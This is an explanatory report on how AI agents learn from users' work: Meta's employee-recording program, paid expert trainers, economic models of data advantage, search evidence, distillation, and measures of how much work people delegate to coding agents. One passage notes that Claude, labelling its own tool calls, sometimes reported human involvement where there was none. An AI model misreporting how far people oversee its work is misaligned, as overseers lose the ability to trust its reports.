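OpenAI tells users on its help pages that authorized staff and outside service providers may read their content to improve the models unless they opt out, and asks them not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed. Cox's source doubted that users realize this. That is one person's impression, though the requests for secrecy support it. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human reviewers.

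### Meta's recording of its own staff

An employer can record its own staff doing the kind of work that business customers keep out of training, and it doesn't have to buy the records. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on the work computers of most of its US employees to record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, with occasional screenshots, under a program called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). The software ran on a list of approved apps and websites, and Meta told staff in the memo announcing it that they could help just by doing their daily work, according to Fortune (2026). The list included Gmail, and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, advised worried employees not to check personal email at work, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

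Meta said it wanted examples of people doing ordinary computer tasks, such as choosing from dropdown menus, because its models were good at coding but bad at these tasks. Its executives also described larger aims. In a memo, Bosworth looked forward to agents that "primarily do the work" while employees "direct, review and help them improve". On April 30, the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told staff that models learn by watching smart people, and that Meta's employees were on average more intelligent than the people it could hire for such tasks. In the leaked audio, quoted by Common Dreams, he said that having engineers build tools and solve problems for the models would improve Meta's coding models faster than rivals could improve theirs.

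When an employee asked about opting out, Bosworth replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Staff who organized the *Petition Against Meta's Model Capability Initiative* complained that executives had been allowed to opt out. They also said nobody had shown them a completed privacy review, though Bosworth said the project had passed one. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews.

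European staff were supposed to be exempt because of stricter privacy law. The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* noted that Valerio De Stefano, a legal scholar at York University, was among those who warned that such recording would probably break EU data protection rules. The exemption may not have worked fully. The OECD's *Meta's AI Employee Tracking Tool Raises EU Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, cites reports that the tool also captured data about people outside the US. This could easily happen if, say, an American employee's screen showed a message from a colleague in Dublin.

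On April 23, within days of the first reports about MCI, Meta announced that it would lay off about 10% of its workforce, roughly 8,000 people. It gave efficiency as the reason, while it was spending heavily on data centers. The recordings can't have replaced those workers, because Meta had barely started collecting them, but employees could reasonably suspect a connection. Meta also moved some 6,500 engineers and product managers into a unit that wrote problems its models couldn't yet solve, and told them to join or leave the company. It later let them choose whether to take part, according to The State of AI.

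Opposition grew over the spring. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reported that in May, flyers in several US offices called the tracking software an "Employee Data Extraction Factory", and some UK staff began a union drive. More than 1,800 employees eventually signed the petition. They feared that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time, but the petitioners called for the company to end it altogether.

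Meta paused MCI on June 22, after finding on June 18 that anyone in the company could open some of the recorded data. The exposed data filled 45,000 database tables and included prompts, private conversations and performance data, according to documents described in WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly. MCI was still suspended in September, and Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the program resumed.

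Bosworth later said that the recordings had also been less useful than Meta had hoped because they were too repetitive. In an interview covered by The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said that variety matters far more than volume and that repeated examples in effect count as one. He said this was why Meta had allowed more opt-outs, while WIRED credited the protests. Both could be true, since Meta would lose less by letting people opt out if it already had enough recordings of people using menus.

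It is unclear whether Meta trained any model on the data. The Executive Brief ran an article headlined *Meta’s employee keystroke program trained internal AI after staff raised tracking concerns*, but it is a minor outlet. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which checked its claims against the original news reports, found that published accounts contradict each other and does not say which is right. Business Standard reported that Meta had not said how it used the data. Bosworth's account shows that a researcher was working with a processed version of the data, so Meta had done more than store the recordings. The researcher could have been preparing a training run or only testing the data's quality.

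### Professionals who teach AI for pay

Other people do this work voluntarily, for money. Doctors, lawyers and bankers write tasks from their own fields and grade the AI's answers, typically for between $20 and $200 an hour, according to Token Runner. Mercor, one platform that hires them, says it pays more than $2 million a day. At an assumed average of $100 an hour, that would pay for 20,000 hours of work a day, or 2,500 people working eight hours each. AI companies also want finished work. In January 2026, OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload samples of real work products, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. Such samples could be another way for work from business settings to enter training, and the contractor's former employer or client might well object.

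A paid demonstration has advantages over a recording of ordinary work. The AI company can request the cases its model gets wrong, which addresses Bosworth's complaint about repetition. The expert also agrees to the arrangement and knows what it pays. But people who know someone is watching may tidy up their work and leave out the false starts and workarounds that make up much of a real job.

The work can end suddenly. In September 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed at least 500 of its AI tutors, telling them by email that it no longer needed "most generalist AI tutor positions" and would hire specialist tutors faster. Demand seems to move toward rarer knowledge once models have learned more common knowledge. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, considers this a natural evolution of human work. The economist Daron Acemoglu replies that the number of people in these jobs is small compared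 with the number AI will replace.

### Why a worker might keep a method secret

Hourly pay covers the time an expert spends teaching an AI, but it may not cover what the expert loses afterwards if the AI, or anyone using it, can do the same work. An example with invented numbers shows how large the payment would have to be to cover both.

Suppose a tax specialist earns $100,000 a year, $20,000 of it for being unusually good at spotting a certain kind of error in company accounts. The employer offers a $5,000 bonus to anyone who works through such cases with an agent and corrects its mistakes. Once the agent has learned the method, any colleague can use it to find these errors, and the following year the specialist's pay falls to $80,000.

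Keep the method secret: $100,000 + $100,000 = $200,000

Reveal the method: $105,000 + $80,000 = $185,000

The specialist is better off this year but $15,000 worse off over the two years, and should ask for at least $20,000. The price is lower if the agent may fail to learn the method, or if the specialist cares less about next year's money than this year's. In general, revealing pays when

B > d × p × L

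where B is the bonus, L is the fall in next year's pay, p is the chance that the agent learns the method, and d is the value today of a dollar next year. With L at $20,000, p at 0.5 and d at 0.9, the bonus must exceed $9,000. A specialist with ten years left to work would ask for several times more.

If the method is worth more than that to the employer, both sides could gain from a deal. But the employer can't tell what the method is worth before seeing it, and doesn't need to pay once the agent has learned it. A promise to keep the specialist's pay up is hard to enforce over several years. Economists have studied a similar problem, the ratchet effect, in which workers slow down because they expect the boss to raise the target if they work fast. In formal models, employers who cannot commit to future terms have to pay a lot up front to get workers to show what they can do.

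The specialist's bargaining position is much weaker if others know the method. Suppose ten specialists know it, each with $9,000 in expected pay at stake. The employer needs only one of them, so it could pay one specialist $10,000. That person would come out $1,000 ahead, while the other nine would lose $81,000 in total. Anyone who expects a colleague to take the money would do better to accept even a small offer, because their own pay will fall either way. If the ten bargained as a group, they would refuse anything below $90,000. The employer could afford that, since it expects to save that much on their pay alone.

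Withholding their work from training achieves even less for most people who use agents. When a company pools the work of millions of customers, one person's sessions make almost no difference to what the agent learns, so opting out protects a programmer's privacy but not their bargaining power. The companies don't bargain for the data, either. GitHub gives users the same features whether or not they share it.

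The example assumes that the agent makes the specialist's knowledge less valuable. A specialist might instead win a promotion for sharing it, or earn more by supervising an agent that handles a hundred times as many accounts. A specialist who expects either outcome has a negative L and no reason to hold back, but still has a reason to care who gets credit. In customer support, a tool has learned from the best workers' conversations and passed their methods on to less experienced colleagues. The best workers gain little from that unless someone pays them for it.

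Documented cases of people hiding methods from an AI for this reason are hard to find. The closest is at Meta, where some staff repeatedly ignored a request for their consent and others found ways to disable the software in their device settings, according to heise online's *After protests*. But fear of replacement was only one of their motives, along with privacy and anger at being forced, and concealing how they use a dropdown menu would not protect their salaries. Their resistance shows that workers will withhold records when they object to the terms, but not how often they withhold expertise to protect their pay.

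Such withholding would be hard to detect anyway. If the developer in the login example had fixed the agent's code by hand and said nothing, the chat log would look the same as if the first attempt had been good enough.

### Pay, bargaining and consent

Employers can argue that they have already paid for the work. In the United States, the employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs, along with the laptop and software they use to write it. The employer may also have paid for years of training that made those employees good at the job. Many companies already record calls and study how their best people work. On this view, Bosworth's reply about the "work provided laptop" just stated the ordinary terms of employment.

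This argument is strong for the finished product but weaker for the skill behind it. A company owns the tax specialist's reports, but the specialist can normally take the ability to write them to another employer, and being able to leave helps keep their pay up. Detailed recordings could let the company keep a usable copy of that ability. Employees who accepted their salaries before such recording existed had no chance to ask for more in return, though new employees could if the company told them about it before they signed.

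Paying people for their data would recognize this, but the price is hard to set. An hourly rate for recordings would reward Meta's staff mostly for the repetitive clicks that Bosworth said were worth least. Paying each person for the difference their own data makes can leave a group with almost nothing, even though it sounds fairer. Suppose records from 10,000 people together make an agent worth $10 million more, but removing any one person's records makes no measurable difference. Each person would then receive about zero, whereas an equal share of the added value would be $1,000.

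Collective bargaining suits cases like this because a union can negotiate over the $10 million as a whole. It also suits the ten tax specialists, none of whom can hold out for a good price alone. An agreement could also limit what the company does with the recordings or guarantee jobs for a period. Meta's employees won several concessions by protesting together, although it took a data leak to stop the program. A union can do less about outsiders. If the employer can buy the same method from a retired specialist through a platform like Mercor, its own staff can only delay the result by refusing.

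Consent rules would give workers the right to refuse, as Meta now says it would. They work best for protecting privacy, because the harm falls mainly on the person recorded. But an employee worried about layoffs may not feel free to say no, which is one reason European law discourages relying on consent at work. Consent also does little to protect a shared skill, because if nine of the ten tax specialists refused, the agent would still learn the method from the tenth.

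## Does more usage give an agent's maker a lasting lead?

Dong and colleagues, who built Tencent's code-completion tool, think more usage does give an agent's maker a lasting lead. They expect the underlying language models to become about equally good, so that companies will compete on knowledge that never reached the internet, such as how one firm's billing code fits together. An agent that works inside companies comes across this knowledge every day, but a rival without customers has no access to it. They suggest that records of use could eventually contribute more to an agent's ability than pre-training, the initial training on public text.

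Some investors make a similar argument about other office work. In December 2025, the venture capital firm Foundation Capital predicted that the next very large software companies would be built on records of how people make decisions at work, such as why a manager approved an unusual discount. It thought start-ups whose agents do the work were best placed to capture these records.

Useful data gives an agent's maker a lasting lead only if rivals can't collect it, buy it or do without it, and if each further batch improves the product enough for customers to care. Tencent's own figures suggest that even a small rival might be able to collect enough. At the rate Tencent's developers use the tool, a rival with only 1,000 daily users would receive 273,000 requests a day. If one request in fifty (an invented figure) gave a usable example, the rival would match the size of Tencent's main training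 set, 50,000 examples, in ten days.

### How an entrant can beat a company with more data

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2020) model an incumbent and an entrant that compete for the same customers over successive periods and whose products improve as customers use them. A firm's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer. The standalone value, s, is what the product would be worth if the firm had learned nothing from its customers. The learning function, f(N), is the value the firm has added by learning from N earlier periods of sales, and it stops rising once the firm has learned all it can.

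Both firms have the same costs and compete on price, so whichever can offer the better deal gets all the customers. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar received next period.

Suppose the incumbent's agent has a standalone value of 10 and has gained 4 from learning that is now complete, for a total of 14. The entrant has a better design, worth 12, but no data. One period of sales would add 3 and bring its agent to 15. (These numbers are invented.)

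In the first period, the incumbent can offer customers something worth 14 at cost. The entrant's agent is worth 2 less, so the entrant has to sell at 2 below cost to match that offer. From the second period on, its agent is worth 1 more than the incumbent's, and it can charge 1 above cost. With δ at 0.9, the present value of its profit per customer is

−2 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = −2 + 9 = 7

The entrant takes the market, although it started with no data and will never gain as much from data as the incumbent did. In effect, it buys the data it needs for 2 per customer. The incumbent can't prevent this by cutting its price below cost, because it has nothing left to learn and would face the same entrant in the same position after a period of losses.

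More generally, Hagiu and Wright show that the entrant wins if its advantage in standalone value is at least

Δ = (1 − δ) × Σ δᵗ × [incumbent's f after t more periods − entrant's f after t more periods]

with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Δ is the incumbent's average advantage from learning over the whole future, with nearer periods counting for more, if each firm could keep all the customers. In the example, Δ is 4 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.3, and the entrant's standalone advantage is 2.

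Small changes can reverse the result. If δ were below two-thirds, perhaps because the entrant's investors were impatient, the early loss would outweigh the later profits. If the entrant needed four periods of sales to gain its 3 points, it would lose 2 in each period and just fail to break even. And if the incumbent still had one more point to gain from the next period's data, both agents would be worth 15 from then on, and the entrant could never recover its loss. How much each firm can still learn, and how quickly, therefore matters more than how much data it already has.

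In this model, the firm that creates more value over time always wins, but customers may get little of that value. In the example, the entrant's agent improves from 12 to 15, but customers never get a better deal than the 14 they would get from the incumbent if it sold at cost, and the entrant keeps the rest.

Other assumptions make the leader much harder to beat. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a model by Prüfer and Schottmüller in which user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small rival launches a better product, the leader can match it quickly and at lower cost. Investors foresee this and refuse to fund the rival, so the leader has little reason to innovate either. In Hagiu and Wright's model, by contrast, the entrant's design stays better forever. Which model fits agents better depends largely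 on whether a leader can copy a new design before the entrant has collected enough data.

### Learning from everyone and learning from one customer

The example assumes that firms learn from all customers' pooled data (across-user learning). Hagiu and Wright find that when firms learn from each customer's own data alone (within-user learning), the same firm wins but profits are lower.

To see why, suppose the entrant's standalone value is 11 instead of 12, so a period of data would bring its agent to 14, level with the incumbent's. Its standalone advantage is now 1, which is less than 1.3, so the incumbent keeps the market. With across-user learning, no single customer can improve the entrant's agent by choosing it. Each customer therefore compares 14 with 11, and the incumbent can charge 3 above cost in every period. These profits are worth 3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 30 today.

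Under within-user learning, a customer who spent one period with the entrant would then have two equally good agents, and competition would push the price down to cost. Customers who expect this will stay with the incumbent only if it lowers its prices enough to give up most of its profit. It keeps 3 of the 30 under Hagiu and Wright's formula. If customers don't look ahead, it can keep all 30, and many people who choose an agent probably don't think that far ahead.

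Within-user learning also does nothing to attract new customers. *Is knowledge power?*, a companion article by Hagiu and Wright, gives the example of a smart thermostat, which learns one household's habits but is no better for the next household. Similarly, a company may be reluctant to leave an agent that has memorized its code, but this gives the agent's maker no advantage in selling to other companies.

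Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Data-enabled learning*, consider it misleading to describe the benefits of pooled data as a network effect, as people often do. A messaging app is more useful when more of one's friends are on it, so a better app can fail because nobody wants to switch first. Developers, however, can use whichever agent is best today and change tomorrow, whatever other developers do.

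A true network effect arises only when customers have a reason to predict each other's choices. They can have one if the product improves while they are committed to it, such as when a company signs a one-year contract for an agent that its maker updates every few hours. They can also have one if across-user and within-user learning occur together, even when the product is free and customers can leave at any time.

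Suppose two free agents start with no data. Learning from everyone will add 3 to the value of whichever agent all the customers choose, and remembering a customer's own past work will add 2 after one period. With δ at 0.9, an agent whose standalone value is almost 1.8 higher can lose if each customer expects the others to choose its rival. A customer who chose the better agent alone would miss the shared learning, and one who switched later would leave their personal history behind. If either kind of learning were missing, this problem would disappear. Many agents now have both, because their makers train on pooled traces and store memories for each customer.

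Hagiu and Wright still expect such effects to be weaker than ordinary network effects. Customers don't see data improving the product, so they seldom think about who else is contributing. A challenger can buy data or write a better algorithm, whereas nothing can substitute for users on a new messaging app. The leader also has to keep cleaning data and retraining its models, while a marketplace can keep attracting buyers and sellers with little work from its owner.

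### Why forced data sharing can backfire

If data protects a leader, one remedy is to make the leader share it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act already gives rival search engines the right to request search data from dominant ones. Hagiu and Wright show that such a rule can make customers worse off, because a firm that expects to receive data for free has less reason to compete for customers.

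In the original example, the entrant sold at 2 below cost to get data. If a law guarantees it equivalent data after one period, it no longer needs to win at the start, so it stops offering the discount. The incumbent then keeps the customers for one more period and charges them 2 above cost. From the second period on, the customers get the same deal as they would without the law, so they end up worse off by 2. The entrant's profit rises from 7 to 9, and the incumbent earns 2 that it would not have earned without the law.

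The same law helps customers greatly when the entrant is too far behind to compete. In the example with a standalone value of 11, the entrant never offers a discount, because even with data it could only match its rival. Without the law, customers get a deal worth 11 in every period. With shared data, they get 11 in the first period and 14 in each later one, a gain with a present value of 27.

A regulator would therefore have to know whether a challenger was about to spend heavily to win customers. Companies have sold coding agent subscriptions to heavy users for less than it cost to serve them, so there is a real risk of weakening early competition in that market.

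The published version, Hagiu and Wright (2023), *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, also covers user privacy and "killer data acquisitions". The data-sharing result still holds in that version, according to the slides Hagiu (2024), *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. Privacy rules can protect the leader too. If a new rule stopped both firms from learning from customers, the incumbent in the example would keep the 4 points it had already gained, while the entrant would stay at 12 and never take the market.

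### Evidence from search engines

Search engines provide some of the best evidence on the value of usage data. When people type a phrase and click a result, the search company can use those clicks to decide which pages to show the next person who types it.

In April 2020, Klein and colleagues ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. Cliqz produced results for 5,000 real queries using the same algorithm but 12 amounts of past user data, ranging from 0.1% to 100% of what it had. Assessors rated a sample of these results, along with Google's and Bing's, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

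For popular queries, the search engine Cliqz's results stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data, and they were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which Cliqz's users typed about once a week, the results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when Cliqz used all its data. Rare queries made up 74% of all searches, so average quality can keep rising with more data long after the common cases have levelled off.

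The experiment doesn't show that Google's data would have closed the gap, since part of the gap may come from Google's better algorithm. Klein and colleagues conclude that sharing data is necessary for more competition in search but probably not enough.

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical about data sharing in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. They followed 43,991 phrases that were new to Bing and estimated how much its results improved as people searched for them. Going from one search to 5,000 raised the share of people who clicked on the top result by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for each doubling of the data. They estimate that with all of Google's data, Bing's click rate would rise only from 23.5% to 24.8%, but warn that this estimate depends on strong assumptions and is more speculative than their other findings.

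They also ran a field experiment with 2,354 people. When they asked Google users to choose a search engine, only 1.2% switched to Bing. When they offered people $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 58% accepted, and a third of those chose to keep it afterwards. Most of the people who kept it said it was better than they had expected. In simulations based on the experiment, removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs raised Bing's market share from 11% to 24%, while giving Bing Google's data barely changed it. Google seems to lead Bing more because people have never tried Bing than because Google has more click data.

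The findings from Cliqz and Bing conflict less than the policy conclusions drawn from them. Google has about eight times Bing's share of this market, which is only three doublings, while Cliqz was much further behind. If each doubling of usage data improves results by about the same amount, a tiny company would gain a lot by catching up and a large runner-up would gain little. For agents, this would mean that usage data gives the big makers a larger advantage over start-ups than over each other.

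Rare requests make up much of agent work, as they do in search. A search engine depends heavily on what people clicked after typing the same or a similar phrase. But an agent can often solve a problem it has no record of by reasoning from general knowledge, and it can run tests to check the solution, so it should need fewer past examples of each rare task than a search engine does.

On the other hand, quality probably matters more to people who use agents than to people who use search engines. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results, Bing's market share fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, too little to rule out chance. A searcher can scroll down to a better link, but a company whose agent breaks its payment system may lose a day's sales, so it has more reason to pay for a small gain in reliability. Search is therefore a poor guide to how customers would respond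 to a better agent, though it is a good guide to how learning from data slows down.

### What can replace usage data

A better method can make up for having less data. Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, shows this with a simple statistical model. A firm learns from n examples, using a method that could explain a share S of the differences between cases if it had unlimited data. With n examples, it explains roughly

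V = S ÷ (1 + (1/S − 1)/n)

If S is 0.1, a firm with 1,000 examples explains 9.9% of the differences, and a rival with 100 examples explains 9.2%. If the rival finds a method with an S of 0.2, it explains 19.2% with the same 100 examples, about twice as much as the leader.

In Rizzi's model, better methods make extra examples more valuable when data is scarce and less valuable when it is plentiful. The switch comes at 171 examples when S is 0.1 and at 3 when S is 0.5. These figures are for prediction from one variable and don't apply to language models. But the model gives a reason to expect a data lead to shrink as everyone's methods improve, at least for tasks with plenty of examples.

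Speech recognition went through such a change. According to Hagiu and Wright, users once had to train dictation software to recognize their voices, which made it hard to switch. Developers then trained better systems on existing speech databases. These worked for almost anyone immediately, and many companies could offer them. Something similar could happen with code completion, where a much stronger base model might outperform Tencent's small one without any of Tencent's corrections.

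Agents can learn in simulated environments, which require computing power rather than customers. Cursor's own training shows that this works well for tasks with a clear test of success, such as repairing a program. It helps less with interpreting vague instructions or judging how often a user wants the agent to stop and ask a question.

A rival can also pay experts, through platforms such as Mercor, to demonstrate the tasks its agent fails at. It may not need many sources, because a few large farms, hospitals or law firms can sometimes supply enough data for a whole application, as Hagiu and Wright point out. Similarly, one bank that let an agent's maker train on its work could provide more examples of payment code than a million hobbyists.

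Some traces are harder to buy. Hagiu and Wright describe x.ai, a start-up (unrelated to Elon Musk's company) whose agent arranged meetings by email. Google had vast numbers of emails and calendar entries, but x.ai's founder, Dennis Mortensen, said Google had no data on how people respond when an agent negotiates with them. Such data, like developers' reactions to a coding agent, doesn't exist until someone puts an agent to work. The first company to release a new kind of agent therefore has an advantage, but it shrinks once rivals have agents of their own.

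Finally, a rival can learn from the leader's product. In distillation, a company sends requests to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The rival's model can pick up behavior that the leader developed with users' help, even if the rival never sees those users' traces. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they were trying to copy abilities including coding and tool use. OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek a year earlier.

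Both companies' terms forbid customers from using the companies' model output to train competing models. These bans give the companies grounds to close accounts and probably deter established businesses that could be sued. They do much less to stop a company abroad that uses false names.

However, distillation threatens a lead in common tasks much more than a lead in obscure ones. The rival gets answers only to the questions it asks, and it may not know which unusual problems the leader's customers have. It also can't access the memories and instructions that the leader's agent has stored for a particular customer.

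### What Composer shows

Cursor's Composer model is evidence for both sides of this argument. Cursor began by making editing software and had no large language model of its own. It built Composer 2, released in March 2026, on Kimi K2.5, whose weights Moonshot had published for others to use. Cursor said about a quarter of the computing that went into the finished model was spent on that base. Composer 2 competed with the leading companies' coding models at a much lower price.

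Cursor's model counts against the idea that usage data keeps newcomers out. OpenAI and Anthropic already had huge numbers of users, yet Cursor produced a competitive model in a market that mattered to both. It avoided much of the cost of entry by starting with another developer's free base model, which provided most of what Hagiu and Wright call standalone value.

But Cursor already had plenty of usage data. Its editor had offered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others for years, so the company could observe how developers responded to an agent's work before it had a strong model of its own. Those models attracted the customers, and Cursor avoided much of the early loss that the entrant in the example bore. A start-up that downloaded the same base model today wouldn't have those customers or their records.

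It's unclear how much the records contributed. Training on live use made edits last only slightly longer in Cursor's A/B test, but that test measured one round of refinement on a model that was already good. Cursor may also have used what it knew about its customers to design better simulated tasks. It hasn't published results for a version of Composer trained without any user data, which would be the most informative comparison.

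SpaceX, which has enormous computing power, bought Cursor for $60 billion and used Cursor's data to train Grok 4.5. The price also covered Cursor's customers, engineers and software, so it is weak evidence of what the data alone was worth. The purchase fits the view that data and computing power are worth more together, and it suggests that Cursor's usage data may not have been enough to keep the company competitive on its own.

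### Where a lead could last

A company might use a coding agent to fix failed tests in a popular web framework. Public examples of this work are plentiful, the tests show whether a repair worked, and a rival can practice on thousands of similar problems in simulation. Even a large lead in traces from this work would therefore probably disappear within a few model releases.

The other job is replacing a bank's forty-year-old payment system. Few people have done it, the old system follows rules that nobody wrote down, and a mistake may not show up until the end of the financial year. A maker whose agent had worked through twenty such projects would have records that a rival couldn't easily buy, simulate or distill.

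Rare problems can also keep data valuable after accuracy seems to have levelled off. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, which need a moderate amount of driving data to reach 90% accuracy and far more to reach 99.99%. Most of the economic value comes from that last improvement, because it makes the system safe to use. Small gains in accuracy can also matter a lot when agents do long tasks. The GitHub sessions described earlier averaged about 46 tool calls. If one bad call ruined a task, an agent that got 99% of its calls right would finish 63% of tasks of that length, and one that got 99.9% right would finish 95%. Real agents can recover from many of their mistakes, so the difference is smaller, but a customer may still pay a lot for a tiny gain in accuracy per step.

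A maker's lead should last longer if it comes from knowledge of the work than if it comes from users' reactions to one version of its agent. Those reactions lose much of their value when the maker replaces that version with one that makes different mistakes. Knowledge of how banks' old payment systems work, by contrast, could remain valuable for as long as the banks keep those systems.

This durable knowledge mostly belongs to business customers, and an agent's maker can't pool their work without permission. If the bank refuses, its traces can improve the agent only for the bank. That may help the maker keep the bank as a customer, but it doesn't help the maker win new customers. And if the bank keeps its own transcripts and written instructions, it may be able to take much of what the agent has learned to a competing maker.

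Pooled data is most likely to give a maker a lasting lead where many customers have the same rare problem and agree to let the maker learn from all of them. A hundred hospitals with the same obscure billing software might agree, since each would get an agent that had already learned from the other ninety-nine. But they could also negotiate as a group, and might insist on keeping copies of the records so they could switch makers later.

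## Do people hand over more work as agents improve?

Programmers hand agents more work, and more valuable work, than they did a year ago, and agents have improved greatly over the same period. Better agents are probably one cause of the increase, but the available data can't separate their effect from that of several other causes. None of the data links the increase to training on users' traces.

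### Four measures of delegation

People can delegate more by giving an agent more tasks, giving it harder tasks, letting it run longer unattended, or approving fewer of its steps. Any of these can change without the others. If the developer in the login example switches to an agent that works twice as fast, the unattended time halves, although the task is the same. If the developer then lets the agent run commands without asking, the number of approved steps falls to zero, but the developer still hasn't delegated any more work.

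People lose practice at the tasks they stop doing, so the number and difficulty of delegated tasks are the best guide to lost skill. Running times and approvals are a better guide to how closely people supervise the agent. Companies can also measure these more easily, because software logs them automatically. To judge how hard a task was, a person or, more often, another AI model has to read the trace.

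### Running time and approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has the most detailed public figures on how long agents run. The company timed each turn in Claude Code from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also roughly stable.

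Only the longest turns got longer. The 99.9th percentile, a length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. If users run a million turns a day, this figure depends on the longest thousand, which a few hundred enthusiasts could produce.

The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of Claude Code users doubled by mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Some of the earlier rise may likewise have come from people who had time for ambitious projects in December.

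By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (Baumann and colleagues' much higher figure, half of all prompts, also counts objections in the user's next message.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action but keep watching, and intervene when something goes wrong.

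That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. The approval figures also don't show that individuals changed their habits. They cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study was published had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have liked automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked the agent had probably left long before their 750th session.

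Anthropic also examined almost a million tool calls made through its API, the service that other companies use to build products on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. These figures are probably too high, because Claude labeled the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. All the data comes from Anthropic, which can't see whether a customer's staff review the work later.

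Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* provides an outside check, though on the same agent, using records from companies that use Claude Code. The median turn lasted one minute, the shortest its method can record, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. But one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish, and another did nothing but check on something every ten minutes. A long turn therefore doesn't necessarily mean the job was difficult.

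### The value of delegated tasks

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring how demanding the tasks are. It covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. For each session, a model estimated what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, using real job postings as a guide. The average estimate rose by 27% over the seven months, with increases of about 43% for building new software and 32% for fixing broken code.

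These estimates are coarse, and Anthropic uses them mainly to compare tasks over time. They also measure price rather than difficulty, and a model reading the transcript may estimate a higher price because the agent achieved more, even if the user asked for the same thing. Still, estimated prices rose in almost every kind of work, so the increase didn't come only from users moving to more expensive kinds.

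The kinds of work changed too. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The share spent deploying and running software grew from 14% to 21%, and the combined share for writing documents and analyzing data grew from about 10% to 20%.

People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. In a typical session, the user sent about four prompts, and the agent took around ten actions after each one.

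People who seemed to know more about the task delegated more per prompt. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, and an expert's about twelve. The difference remained when Anthropic compared similar work by people in similar occupations using the same family of models. This counts against the idea that people delegate mainly because they can't do the work themselves. However, a model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, and a precise request lets an agent do more before it needs further instructions. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person present, where people probably delegate the most.

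### How much of its own work Anthropic delegates

Anthropic's staff have delegated most of their programming to Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's first release in February 2025. The share had reached 90% by the autumn, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, cited in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026).

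The figures for research are lower but have risen faster. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. Leading means doing most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. The share Claude led had been under 1% in February. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic listed about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so the figures depend on Claude's assessment of its own role.

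An agent's share of the work can rise without people giving up work they used to do. If engineers write 100 changes a month by hand and an agent adds 900 that nobody would otherwise have made, the agent's share is 90%, but the engineers get as much practice as before. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog made a similar objection, that such shares ignore how AI changes what work a company does. Anthropic describes a case of this kind from April 2026, in which Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced a class of errors a thousandfold. The supervising engineer thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. But at least some of Anthropic's staff have stopped coding by hand, including one who hadn't written any code for about five months.

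### Other companies and other kinds of work

Much less data is available from other companies. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025, so overall use of coding agents has clearly grown. But sessions on GitHub's own cloud agent platform fell by more than two-thirds between April and September 2026, so use hasn't grown for every agent.

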